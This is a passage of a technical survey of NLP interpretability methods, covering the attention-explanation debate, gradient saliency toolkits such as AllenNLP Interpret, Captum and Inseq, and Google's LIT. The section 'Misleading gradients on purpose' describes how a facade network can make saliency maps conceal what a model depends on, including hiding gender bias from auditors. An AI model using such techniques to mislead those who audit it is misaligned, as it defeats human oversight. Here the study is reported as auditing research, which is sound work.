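Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. The search set each weight freely, one input at a time, whereas a real model computes its weights with parameters that it learned along with everything else. A film review of 179 tokens gives 179 numbers to adjust and only one output to preserve, so it is no surprise that a search succeeds. They ran four tests of their own, on the same kind of network:

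- They fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On the two news tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01. Attention was barely needed there, so they considered those tasks useless for settling the question.
- They trained the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences they varied little. On the diabetes task they varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive.
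- They trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as it could. Here the weights had to come from one set of parameters that worked for every input.
- They gave various sets of weights to a simple model that looks at each word separately and can't see its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, the simple model should benefit.

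The imitation test partly supported Jain and Wallace. Models with clearly different attention could match the original's F1 score on all four remaining tasks. They couldn't move as far from the original weights as the free search had, however, without their predictions drifting. The test with the simple model produced these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
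|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights helped the simple model on every task. The imitator's weights were much worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks. On diabetes, they beat equal weights but fell well short of the original's. They did as well as the original's only on anemia, where the two sets of weights were more alike. Ordinary training therefore does put attention on words that are useful for the task. But this doesn't prove that the original network relied on those words, because a second network can reach nearly the same predictions with weights that are far less useful to the simple model.

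Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful one, which identifies the inputs actually responsible for the output. If two very different heatmaps go with the same output, neither can be treated as that explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a person, even if another exists, although only tests with people can show how plausible it is. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely conceded the point about faithful explanations, and said that researchers looking for one true account of a decision should hesitate to read it from attention. This concession applies to BertViz users who want to know why a model chose a word, because they are asking for a faithful explanation.

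Later papers narrowed both positions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that an imitator must also reproduce the original model's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and therefore similar attention. If so, failing to find very different weights is weaker evidence than it seems. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the imitation method didn't produce different attention at all for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Weights seem easier to replace when the model only has to choose between two labels. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports the explanation based on mixing, since it found that attention agreed better with the importance of the hidden states than with the importance of the input words.

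Neither side of the 2019 dispute had tested a transformer. The argument about mixing should apply even more strongly to transformers, because after the first layer each position may already contain information from many others, and the next layer mixes the positions again.

### Value vectors and paths through the layers

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring attention weights together with the value vectors that BertViz leaves out. For each token, they use the head's output matrix to map the value vector into the residual stream, multiply the result by the attention weight, and take the length of the final vector.

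To see how much this can change, suppose the weights are 0.14, 0.28 and 0.58, as in the earlier BertViz example, and the three transformed value vectors have lengths of 5, 1 and 0.1.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Second | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Third | 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.058 |

The third token has the heaviest line in BertViz and contributes the least, about a twelfth as much as the first.

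Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, where the separator gets much of the attention but contributes little because its value vectors are very short. Clark's gradient analysis had also suggested this. In a translation model, the corrected measure matched source words to their translations better than the raw weights did, so some of the odd pairings in earlier heatmaps may have come from ignoring the values. The correction still covers only one head in one layer. Two long vectors can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may not use what the head adds.

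*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) addressed the mixing between layers with a method called attention rollout. For each layer, rollout averages the heads, then averages the result with a grid in which each position attends only to itself, which represents the residual stream. It then multiplies these grids from the first layer to the last. If a position in layer 2 gives 0.6 to a second position, which in layer 1 gave 0.5 to a third, that path is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and rollout adds up all such paths. Rollout scores matched the effect of blanking out input words better than raw attention did. But rollout uses only the attention weights, so it has the fault that Kobayashi and colleagues corrected, and averaging the heads hides their differences.

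Recent evidence still does not support treating raw attention weights as explanations. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, average attention weights did not distinguish failures from successes. "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed, and the forbidden word received 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. These are averages over many heads, so they could hide a difference in one or two of them.

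### Gender bias by intervention

Vig returned to gender bias in GPT-2, this time with a method for changing the model's internal values. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) borrowed the method from statistics, where researchers use it to estimate how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. For example, a drug might relieve pain both directly and by improving sleep.

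To study attention, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", followed by one of two continuations. With "was caring", "she" refers to the nurse, which fits the stereotype. With "was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer. They measured bias as the probability of the second continuation divided by that of the first. Changing "she" to "he" should raise this ratio, because the stereotype then favours the farmer. The relative change in the ratio is the *total effect* of the pronoun.

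For the *indirect effect* of a head, they kept "she" in the prompt but gave the head the attention weights it would have had with "he". Everything else in the model ran as usual. If *y* is the original ratio and *y′* the ratio after this replacement, the indirect effect is *y′*/*y* − 1. With made-up numbers, suppose the ratio is 0.5 with "she" and 2 with "he", a total effect of 3. If transplanting one head's weights raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.6, that head's indirect effect is 0.2. (This is a form of activation patching.)

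Most heads had almost no indirect effect, and the larger effects came from a few heads in the middle layers. Changing about ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of changing all of them. The combined effect of several components could also be larger or smaller than their separate effects would suggest, so a ranking of single heads doesn't fully describe how they work together.

Vig's 2019 BertViz picture showed one head in which "She" attended to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". The experiment supports the general idea behind the picture, that a few specialized heads link pronouns to occupations in stereotyped ways. It also used many prompts instead of two, measured the effect on the output, and included a comparison with every other head. Part of the pronoun's effect did not pass through the attention weights, so no attention viewer could have shown it.

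## Saliency toolkits, 2019–2023

A gradient reflects every route from an input word to the output, including attention weights, value vectors and feed-forward blocks. Jain and Wallace had already used gradients to evaluate attention, and researchers who studied image models had used them for years to draw saliency maps, which score each part of the input by how much it mattered to one prediction. Saliency maps for text usually shade each token by its score.

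NLP lacked software that worked for more than one kind of model. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) observed in *AllenNLP Interpret* that most existing code dealt with images or with a single language task, so developers of other models rarely used these methods. Their toolkit extended AllenNLP, the Allen Institute for AI's library for building NLP models. They presented it in EMNLP's demonstration track that November.

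### From a prediction to a score for each token

Suppose a classifier labels a film review as positive. AllenNLP Interpret scores the words in four steps:

1. It runs the model and takes the most probable label, here "positive".
2. It treats that label as the correct answer and computes the loss, L = −log p(positive).
3. It computes the gradient of L with respect to the embedding xᵢ of each token. This gradient is a vector with as many entries as the embedding.
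4. It takes the length of that vector as the token's score.

In symbols, with d entries in each embedding,

score(i) = ‖∂L/∂xᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … + gᵢd²)

where gᵢ₁ to gᵢd are the entries of the gradient. Training would use the true label in step 2. Wallace and colleagues used the model's own output because they wanted to explain the prediction it made, even if that prediction was wrong.

The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against "positive". A high score means that a small change in the word's embedding would change the loss sharply. Scores from different sentences are also hard to compare. With two labels, every gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted label. This factor is 0.4 when the model is 60% sure and 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so all the scores in a sentence are small when the prediction is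 confident. The factor doesn't change their order within the sentence.

In one demonstration, BERT predicts the missing subject of a sentence about someone who "rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It assigns probabilities of 47.1% to "nurse", 16.4% to "woman" and 10.0% to "doctor". The saliency map highlights "her" and "emergency", and Wallace and colleagues conclude that BERT uses both words to predict "nurse". This is plausible and easy to check by changing "her" to "his" and running the model again. Hoover and colleagues later made a similar change to exBERT's test sentence, swapping "nurse" and "doctor".

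### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it can make an input look unimportant where the output has levelled off. For example, the output of the model F(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, averages the gradient over a range of inputs to deal with this problem. The user chooses a baseline x′, an input that contains no information. In AllenNLP Interpret it is a sequence of embeddings filled with zeros. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input and computes

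IGₖ = (xₖ − x′ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xₖ dα

for each entry k of the input, where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For min(x, 1), the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly how much the input raised the output.

With more than one input, the method also divides credit for the output among them. Let F = x₁ × x₂, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of (0, 0). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which grows from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying that average by x₁'s distance from the baseline, 2, gives x₁ a score of 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and multiplying by 3 gives x₂ a score of 3 as well.

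| Method | Score of x₁ = 2 | Score of x₂ = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Integrated gradients sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Here F(2, 3) = 6 and F(0, 0) = 0, so the scores sum to 6. The last row shows how changing the baseline changes the scores. With a baseline of (1, 1), where F = 1, they sum to 5 and the two inputs no longer get equal credit. Zero is a natural baseline for a product of two numbers, but for text, an embedding of zeros isn't any word, so it is less obvious that it represents missing information.

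AllenNLP Interpret also loses completeness in its last step. It reduces each token's vector to a length, and the lengths don't generally sum to the change in output.

SmoothGrad, which Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced in the same year, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input:

score(i) = ‖(1/m) Σⱼ ∂L(x + εⱼ)/∂xᵢ‖

Here m is the number of copies and εⱼ is small, normally distributed random noise that the toolkit adds to every embedding. SmoothGrad helps when the gradient at one point differs from the gradients nearby. For example, the gradient of min(x, 1) at x = 1.05 is 0. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 31% of the copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the score is about 0.31. At x = 2, almost no copies would fall below 1, and the score would still be about 0. SmoothGrad therefore doesn't solve the levelling-off problem unless the noise is large.

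### HotFlip and input reduction

Two other methods in AllenNLP Interpret use gradients to edit the text. Wallace and colleagues call both adversarial attacks, the usual term for changes designed to expose a model's weaknesses.

HotFlip replaces words until the prediction changes. If e is the embedding of the current word and e′ that of a possible replacement, the loss after the swap is approximately

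L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

A single gradient is enough to estimate the effect of substituting any word in the vocabulary. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two words' embeddings, which can be far apart, so the program has to check it by running the model on the edited text. It replaces the word with the largest gradient first, then others until the label changes. In the paper's example, a review calls a film "an interesting story about two lovers" and recommends it "to anyone". Replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" changes the prediction from positive to negative. The new sentence is ungrammatical, but a reader would still take it as praise, so the model seems to give one negative word too much weight. In a targeted version, the user chooses the label the edited text should produce.

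Input reduction removes as many words as it can without changing the prediction, deleting the word with the smallest gradient at each step. The remaining words often make no sense to a person, yet the model's confidence can stay high. Wallace and colleagues applied the method to named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, organizations and places. The word "named" was enough to preserve a person tag, "at" an organization tag, and "in downtown" a location tag. They interpreted the last case as a decision rule that the model tags a location when "in downtown" appears. The phrase was sufficient for that tag in that sentence, but another deletion order might have left different words that also sufficed.

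The online demonstrations show other faults of this kind. A model that predicts whether one sentence contradicts another relied on the word "politics" in the second sentence, and a sentiment classifier labeled a negative text positive because of the phrase "tony hawk style". Such findings are useful even if the scores are imperfect, because developers can test them with new sentences.

### Two functions for six tasks

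All five methods need the gradient of a loss with respect to the token embeddings, but models differ in what they output and how they compute embeddings. Wallace and colleagues handle each of these differences with a separate function.

The function `predictions_to_labeled_instances()` turns a model's output into training examples with the prediction as the label. A sentiment classifier needs one example. If a named entity model tags three names, the function returns three examples, so the user can ask about each name separately. This function is the only code that depends on the task, and for classification it takes three lines.

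The function `get_gradients()` then runs the model on one of these examples. Every AllenNLP model returns a loss when its input includes a label, so the function doesn't depend on what the label means. It attaches a hook to the component that converts tokens into embeddings to record the gradient there. This works for both plain word vectors and BERT. HotFlip also needs a table of embeddings to search for replacements. Some models have no such table because they compute a word's vector from its context. For these, the researchers ran the words of the training set through the model and saved their vectors from the last context-independent layer.

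AllenNLP Interpret covered six tasks: reading comprehension, filling in masked words, text classification, textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), named entity recognition, and coreference resolution (finding expressions that refer to the same thing). Adding SmoothGrad took about ten lines beyond the code for plain gradients. Developers could view a new model for one of the existing tasks on the demonstration website by changing only one line. The toolkit did not need an adapter for each model because AllenNLP already gave all its models the same interface, but it worked only with models inside AllenNLP. TransformerLens later used adapters to address a related problem.

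### Captum and Inseq

Facebook released Captum in 2019 for any model written in PyTorch, the general library that AllenNLP ran on. Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum* presents it as a tool, for images as well as text, that helps developers troubleshoot models and researchers compare new algorithms with old ones. Besides the gradient methods above, Captum includes methods that remove or replace parts of the input and methods that score neurons, layers or training examples.

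Because of this generality, the user has to choose which output to explain, which baseline to use and, for text, how to combine the entries of each token's vector. AllenNLP Interpret came with those choices already made.

Captum reports a "convergence delta" that measures the error in its approximation of the integral in integrated gradients. The project's own description, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, applies the method to a tiny network with three inputs. For one example, the scores are −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067, which sum to about −3.15. The delta is the difference between this sum and the actual change in output from the baseline, here about 0.0000002. If the delta is large, the user can divide the line from the baseline to the input into more steps. A small delta indicates that the approximation is accurate, but the baseline may still be a poor choice.

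In a second example from the same network, the first input affects the output through two of the hidden neurons, but its score is 0 because the two effects cancel. According to the printed weights, the effect per unit of input is (−1) × (−2) = 2 through one neuron and 2 × (−1) = −2 through the other. In Captum's description, a score of 0 means no contribution. That is correct for the net effect, but someone who wanted to know what the network computes would also need Captum's scores for the hidden layer.

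Neither tool handled text generated one token at a time particularly well. In 2023, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues argued in *Inseq* that research had concentrated on classification partly because generation lacked suitable tools. A classifier makes one prediction per text, but a generative model makes one for every token it writes, and each may depend on the prompt and the tokens already written. Inseq therefore produces a table of scores, with a row or column for every generated token. It extends Captum's methods and works with most generative models in the Hugging Face library.

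Inseq also lets the user choose which number to explain at each step. Suppose GPT-2 continues "The manager went home because" with "he was sick". A score for the probability of "he" reflects both why a pronoun comes next and why it is "he" instead of "she". The project's documentation, which Gitpedia's *Inseq* reproduces, shows how to separate the two by taking the gradient of p(he) − p(she). This isolates what favours one pronoun over the other, which is closer to what a researcher studying gender bias wants to know. With invented numbers, if a small change in "because" raises both probabilities by 0.3, its contrastive score is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. If a change in "manager" raises the probability of "he" by 0.2 and lowers that of "she" by 0.1, its score is 0.3. Sarti and colleagues used Inseq to look for gender bias in translation models and to locate factual knowledge inside GPT-2.

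| | AllenNLP Interpret | Captum | Inseq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with | AllenNLP models | Any PyTorch model | Generative models from Hugging Face |
| Chief advantage | Same methods across six language tasks | Wide choice of methods | Scores for every generated token |
| State in 2026 | Unmaintained | Version 0.9.0 | Version 0.7.0 |

Captum and Inseq are still in active use and development in 2026. Captum 0.9.0 reached Anaconda's package collection in about April. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, the preceding version, 0.8.0, improved the attribution of a large language model's output to parts of its prompt. After that version, the developers retired Captum Insights, the interactive viewer that Facebook had launched along with the library. Inseq, by contrast, added interactive visualizations in version 0.7.0 in February 2026.

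AllenNLP stopped adding features in 2022 and released its last version on 18 October of that year (Allen Institute for AI, *allennlp 2.10.1*, 2022). In a notice on the documentation site, its developers promised to fix bugs until 16 December and suggested replacements for most parts of the library. They asked for a new maintainer for Interpret and a companion package on fairness, writing that "There is no alternative to it". The package page still shows the same version and appeal. Captum already offered the main gradient methods by then, so the claim was too strong for those methods. It was fairer for the code that applied them to six tasks, which depended on AllenNLP's interface and could not easily be moved elsewhere.

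### Misleading gradients on purpose

Four members of the AllenNLP Interpret team tested whether a developer could fool the toolkit they had built. Their paper, *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020), imagines a company that wants to hide what its model's predictions depend on from an outside auditor, while keeping the predictions the same.

Wang and colleagues trained a small second network, which they called a facade, to give almost equal scores to all the labels but have very large gradients at words the attacker chose. A function can stay within a narrow range and still have steep slopes if it has many tiny ripples. For example, 0.01 × sin(1000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, yet its slope can reach 10. When they added the facade's output to that of a normal BERT classifier, the classifier determined the prediction while the facade dominated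 the gradient.

The training objective rewarded the facade for putting a large share of the total gradient on the chosen words and for making uniform predictions. It measured each word's share using the dot product of the word's gradient and embedding, rather than the length of the gradient. Merging the weights of the two networks layer by layer produced a model that had the size of BERT-Large and ran with its ordinary code, so an auditor would not see two separate models.

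The predictions barely changed. On sentiment analysis, accuracy went from 92.7% to 92.8% when the facade targeted the first word, and the merged model gave the same answer as the original for 99% of inputs. But the saliency maps changed almost completely. The table shows how often the first word had the highest score.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, original | 8.3% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
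| Sentiment, with facade | 99.5% | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| Sentiment, with facade and weakened gradients | 99.7% | 98.9% | 47.8% |
| Entailment, original | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Entailment, with facade | 98.3% | 97.1% | 2.5% |
| Question answering, original | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Question answering, with facade | 49.0% | 62.7% | 5.6% |

Integrated gradients resisted the basic attack because they average the slope along a path. In one dimension, the average slope equals the total change divided by the distance, so tiny ripples add almost nothing. Wang and colleagues give a related explanation, that two models with equal outputs on all inputs must have equal integrated gradients. But when they also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in nearly half of the sentiment examples. On entailment, the same step raised the figure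 only to 5.6%.

The editing methods, input reduction and HotFlip, also failed. With a facade that targeted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), the share of stop words among the words left by input reduction rose from 21.7% to 61.5% on sentiment analysis and from 16.0% to 63.1% on entailment, but only from 24.2% to 28.1% on question answering. With the first-word facade, HotFlip replaced the wrong words first. The original sentiment classifier changed its answer after one replacement in 31.7% of cases, while a similar share, 31.4%, needed two with the facade.

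In the most serious demonstration, Wang and colleagues trained a model to tell surgeons from physicians in short biographies, after removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that it would learn a strong gender bias. Plain gradients gave gendered pronouns, such as "he" and "her", 15% more weight than the average token. After the researchers added a facade they had already trained for sentiment analysis, the pronouns got 56% less weight than average. Integrated gradients still showed the bias.

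An auditor who has only plain gradients from a developer with something to hide should not trust them. The experiment doesn't show that gradients mislead in a model that nobody has tampered with. The merged model's gradients correctly describe its response to tiny changes in the embeddings, but it is a mistake to infer from them what would happen if a whole word were different. The min(x, 1) example shows that this inference can fail even without an attacker.

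Wang and colleagues advised auditors to use several methods that work as differently as possible. A misleading gradient doesn't affect methods that delete or replace words and observe the output, though other researchers had found ways to fool some of these methods. It was unclear whether one model could fool all the methods at once.

### Comparing methods on ordinary models

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* that a single counterexample doesn't measure how good a method is in general. They compared several methods on unmanipulated models. They trained three kinds of network, including BERT, on three datasets (sentence pairs for entailment, film reviews, and tweets) in which people had marked the words that justified the label.

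Three of the methods used gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network. For each they tried two ways of reducing a token's vector to one number, its length and the mean of its entries. Three others did not use gradients:

- Occlusion replaces one token at a time with zeros and measures the change in the output.
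- Shapley value sampling estimates a token's average effect over many combinations of the other tokens.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behavior around one input.

Atanasova and colleagues scored each method on five properties. For faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring tokens in steps of 10%, up to 100%, and recorded how fast the model's performance fell. They also measured how well the scores agreed with the words people had marked and how well they predicted the model's confidence. The last two properties concern consistency. Two copies of a network with different random starting points should produce similar saliency maps for a text if their activations for it are similar, and a single network should produce similar maps for two texts if its activations for them are similar. The next table gives each method's average across the five measures for BERT, with each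 measure rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | Entailment | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Gradient times input, length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
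| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

A gradient method came first or second for every network and dataset, which supports Wallace and colleagues' choice. But the way each token's vector is reduced to a single number, which users may not notice, can matter more than the choice of method. Gradient times input scored 0.796 on entailment when it used the vector's length and 0.364 when it used the mean. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging many values smooths out the differences between tokens. Cancellation between positive and negative values probably contributes too, since a vector of (3, −3) has a mean of 0 but a length of about 4.2.

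The averages are hard to accept as a measure of explanation quality, because random scores beat both occlusion and Shapley value sampling on film reviews. The averages also combine properties that may conflict. Agreement with people and faithfulness often diverged, as they should if a model has learned to use the wrong words. LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling were best at indicating the model's confidence, although they took much longer to compute.

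The faithfulness test can mislead because a review with half its words masked looks unlike anything in the training data. Performance may fall because the text is strange rather than because important words are missing. Atanasova and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, so we can't combine their ranking with Wang's to determine whether the method that best resists manipulation is also the best on ordinary models.

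### Planting the answer

Masking tests are indirect because nobody knows which words a trained model depends on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings and colleagues addressed this by adding a shortcut to the training data. A shortcut is a superficial cue that happens to predict the label, such as a word that occurs only in positive reviews. Once researchers confirm that the model follows the shortcut, they know which tokens should have the highest scores.

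If an otherwise meaningless word is planted in some training reviews to determine their label, a model can learn that rule and classify those reviews perfectly without judging the film. A saliency method that ranks "wonderful" above the planted word then gives an explanation that is plausible but incorrect. A person looking only at the saliency map would probably prefer it to the correct one.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* proposes a protocol and two metrics for this kind of test and applies them to the four most popular saliency methods in many configurations. The four methods produced different maps even for the same BERT model and the same short film-review sentence. Some configurations that earlier papers had dismissed found shortcuts better than the ones those papers had recommended. This fits the gap that Atanasova and colleagues found between lengths and means. Because results depend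 on the configuration, a name like "integrated gradients" or "gradient times input" is too vague to describe what someone has tested.

Bastings and colleagues also use the protocol to defend saliency methods, but with a narrower claim. They ask whether a method helps developers find shortcuts, which would lead to better data and a better model, and don't require it to explain everything about a prediction. Developers can test a method for this use before relying on it. Bastings and colleagues note that the best-known successes of saliency in image recognition were of this type, with maps revealing that a classifier with excellent test results was relying on the wrong thing.

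This seems the strongest case for saliency tools, and it fits how Wallace and colleagues had used theirs to find "tony hawk style", but it doesn't justify wider use. A method that finds planted words may still miss a shortcut that involves sentence length or a combination of distant words. A method that helps a developer look for accidental shortcuts may also fail for an auditor dealing with a company like the one Wang imagined. Even developers would need to test a method on their own model and task, since a result for one model and task may not hold for another.

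Wang, Atanasova and Bastings tested models that choose a label or select an answer from a passage. Captum and Inseq now support large language models that write free text, but these test results don't necessarily apply to such models. In a generated answer, each token has its own set of scores, and a word may matter only because it influenced an earlier token that the model then took as input.

Planting information in a prompt can still help, because the prompt's writer controls what it contains. One of Inseq's examples gives a language model with 135 million parameters the context "George was sick yesterday." and then "His colleagues asked him to come". The model continues with "to the hospital", and Inseq attributes "hospital" to "sick". This attribution is sensible for a single prompt, and replacing "sick" with "late" and rerunning the model would test it without gradients.

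## The Language Interpretability Tool, 2020–2026

Replacing a word and rerunning the model can test one saliency map, but finding out whether the model behaves that way in general takes many sentences. In 2020, going from one sentence to many usually meant switching to another program. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) note that TensorFlow Model Analysis could calculate metrics for a whole dataset, such as accuracy, while AllenNLP Interpret explained one prediction at a time. Tools that combined several functions, such as Seq2Seq-Vis, often worked with only a few kinds of model. Switching between tools, or adapting a new method from research code, could take days.

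Tenney and colleagues at Google Research built a single tool, usually called LIT. Google released it as open-source software in August 2020, according to Gilbane's *Google open sources LIT for evaluating natural language models* (2020). They designed it around three questions: why the model made a prediction, when it performs poorly, and what happens after a controlled change in the input. In practice, these questions lead into one another. A user might notice an odd saliency map, edit the sentence to test it, and then search the dataset for other sentences with the same problem.

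LIT was similar to two other tools. Google's own What-If Tool let users probe models that assign categories or predict numbers, but it showed only the models' inputs and outputs. Wexler and Tenney (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, explain that language models needed more, including support for generated text and for labels on parts of a sentence. Errudite, from 2019, was designed for language. It had a small programming language for transforming text, and users could evaluate a model over a whole corpus. Tenney and colleagues considered Errudite the most similar tool and claimed that LIT was more flexible because developers could add new tasks, displays and ways of generating examples. Their claim about the design is reasonable, but they didn't measure whether people found errors faster with LIT.

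### Linked panels

LIT runs in a browser. The top half of the screen shows a map of the dataset, a table of its examples and an editor for the selected example. To draw the map, LIT takes a vector that the model computes for each example and reduces it to three dimensions, so examples with similar vectors appear close together. Tabs in the bottom half show the predictions, saliency maps, attention weights and accuracy figures.

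All the panels share one selection. If the user selects a cluster on the map, LIT recalculates the accuracy for those examples alone. Another panel, the confusion matrix, counts how often each correct label goes with each predicted label. Clicking a cell where the two differ selects every example with that error, and the user can save the selection as a named "slice".

The user can create new examples by editing old ones or have LIT generate them. One generator paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. Another swaps chosen words, such as "great" for "terrible", and a third runs HotFlip. LIT records which original each new example came from, so the user can easily compare the two.

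The tool can also show its panels side by side for two models or two examples. In one comparison from Tenney and colleagues, two sentiment classifiers label the same sentence differently. Gradient-based saliency maps highlight the same tokens for both, so the maps alone are not enough to tell which classifier is wrong.

### How LIT knows what to display

The browser panels communicate with a Python server, which runs the models and stores their predictions so that several panels can use them without rerunning the model. A classifier returns probabilities, a translation model returns text, and some models also return gradients or attention weights. Tenney and colleagues ask developers to declare what each field of the data contains, in a function called `spec()`, so that the server can handle these different outputs without separate code for every combination.

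The main example is textual entailment, where the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The dataset declares its fields, and the model declares the inputs it needs and the outputs it returns. The table shows some of these declarations and what LIT can do with them.

| Field | Declared type | Use in LIT |
|---|---|---|
| `premise`, `hypothesis` | Text | Text to display, edit and pass to the model |
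| `label` | One of three categories | Correct answer |
| `genre` | Category | Separate accuracy for each kind of text |
| `probas` | Probabilities of the three categories, with `label` as "parent" | Predictions, accuracy, confusion matrix |
| `output_embs` | Embeddings | Map of the dataset |
| `premise_grad` | Gradients, aligned with the premise's tokens | Saliency map |
| `attention_layer0` | Attention heads, aligned with all the tokens | Attention display |

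Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to a pair of sentences. The part of LIT that calculates accuracy looks for a field of the probability type and finds `probas`. The declaration lists the categories in order (entailment, neutral, contradiction), so the highest probability belongs to "neutral". The "parent" entry names `label` as the field that holds the correct answer. If `label` contains "contradiction", LIT counts an error. None of this code is specific to entailment, so it also works for a sentiment classifier with two categories.

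Panels appear automatically when the fields they need are present. If a developer doesn't declare any embeddings, LIT leaves out the map. The model never reads the `genre` field, but LIT can still use it to check whether accuracy is lower for one kind of text than another.

To connect a new model, a developer writes a Python class with functions that declare the model's inputs, declare its outputs, and run it (`predict()`). The model can use any framework or run on another computer. AllenNLP Interpret could rely on the interface that all AllenNLP models shared, but LIT depends on the developer to describe each model correctly. If the class lists a classifier's categories in the wrong order, LIT will display incorrect accuracy figures. Later versions included a routine for validating models and datasets, though no general check can catch every such mistake.

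### Three case studies

The first case study in *The Language Interpretability Tool* tests how well a BERT sentiment classifier handles negation. Tenney and colleagues searched a standard set of film-review sentences for the word "not" and found 56 matches. To their surprise, the classifier labelled all of them correctly.

That result is not conclusive. A classifier that got 5% of such sentences wrong would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score on 56 of them (0.95⁵⁶ ≈ 0.057). And if most reviews containing "not" are negative, a classifier could score well just by treating the word as a sign of a negative review.

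They looked more closely at a negative example, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", in which the saliency maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive. Keeping "not" and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. A classifier that treated "not" as a bad sign would have called the second version negative, since it also contains "worst". The edits therefore show that the prediction for this sentence depends on how the two words combine. They only suggest that the classifier handles negation well in general, because the other 55 sentences were not tested this way and the search did not cover words such as "never".

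The second case study examines gender bias in a coreference resolution model. Each sentence in the Winogender test set has a pronoun and two people it might refer to, one described by an occupation, such as "technician", and the other by another role, such as "customer". Tenney and colleagues selected the occupations in which women hold less than 25% of US jobs, then split the results by pronoun and by correct answer. When the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time.

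This is much better evidence of bias than Vig's BertViz picture, because it compares the model's answers over a group of sentences instead of its attention on two prompts. However, the figures apply only to that group. When the pronoun refers to the customer, a tendency not to link "she" with "technician" would make the model more accurate on female pronouns, so an average over both kinds of sentence could hide the bias. Dividing the results in several ways at once made the difference visible. Finding out where the model learned the association would require experiments with its training data.

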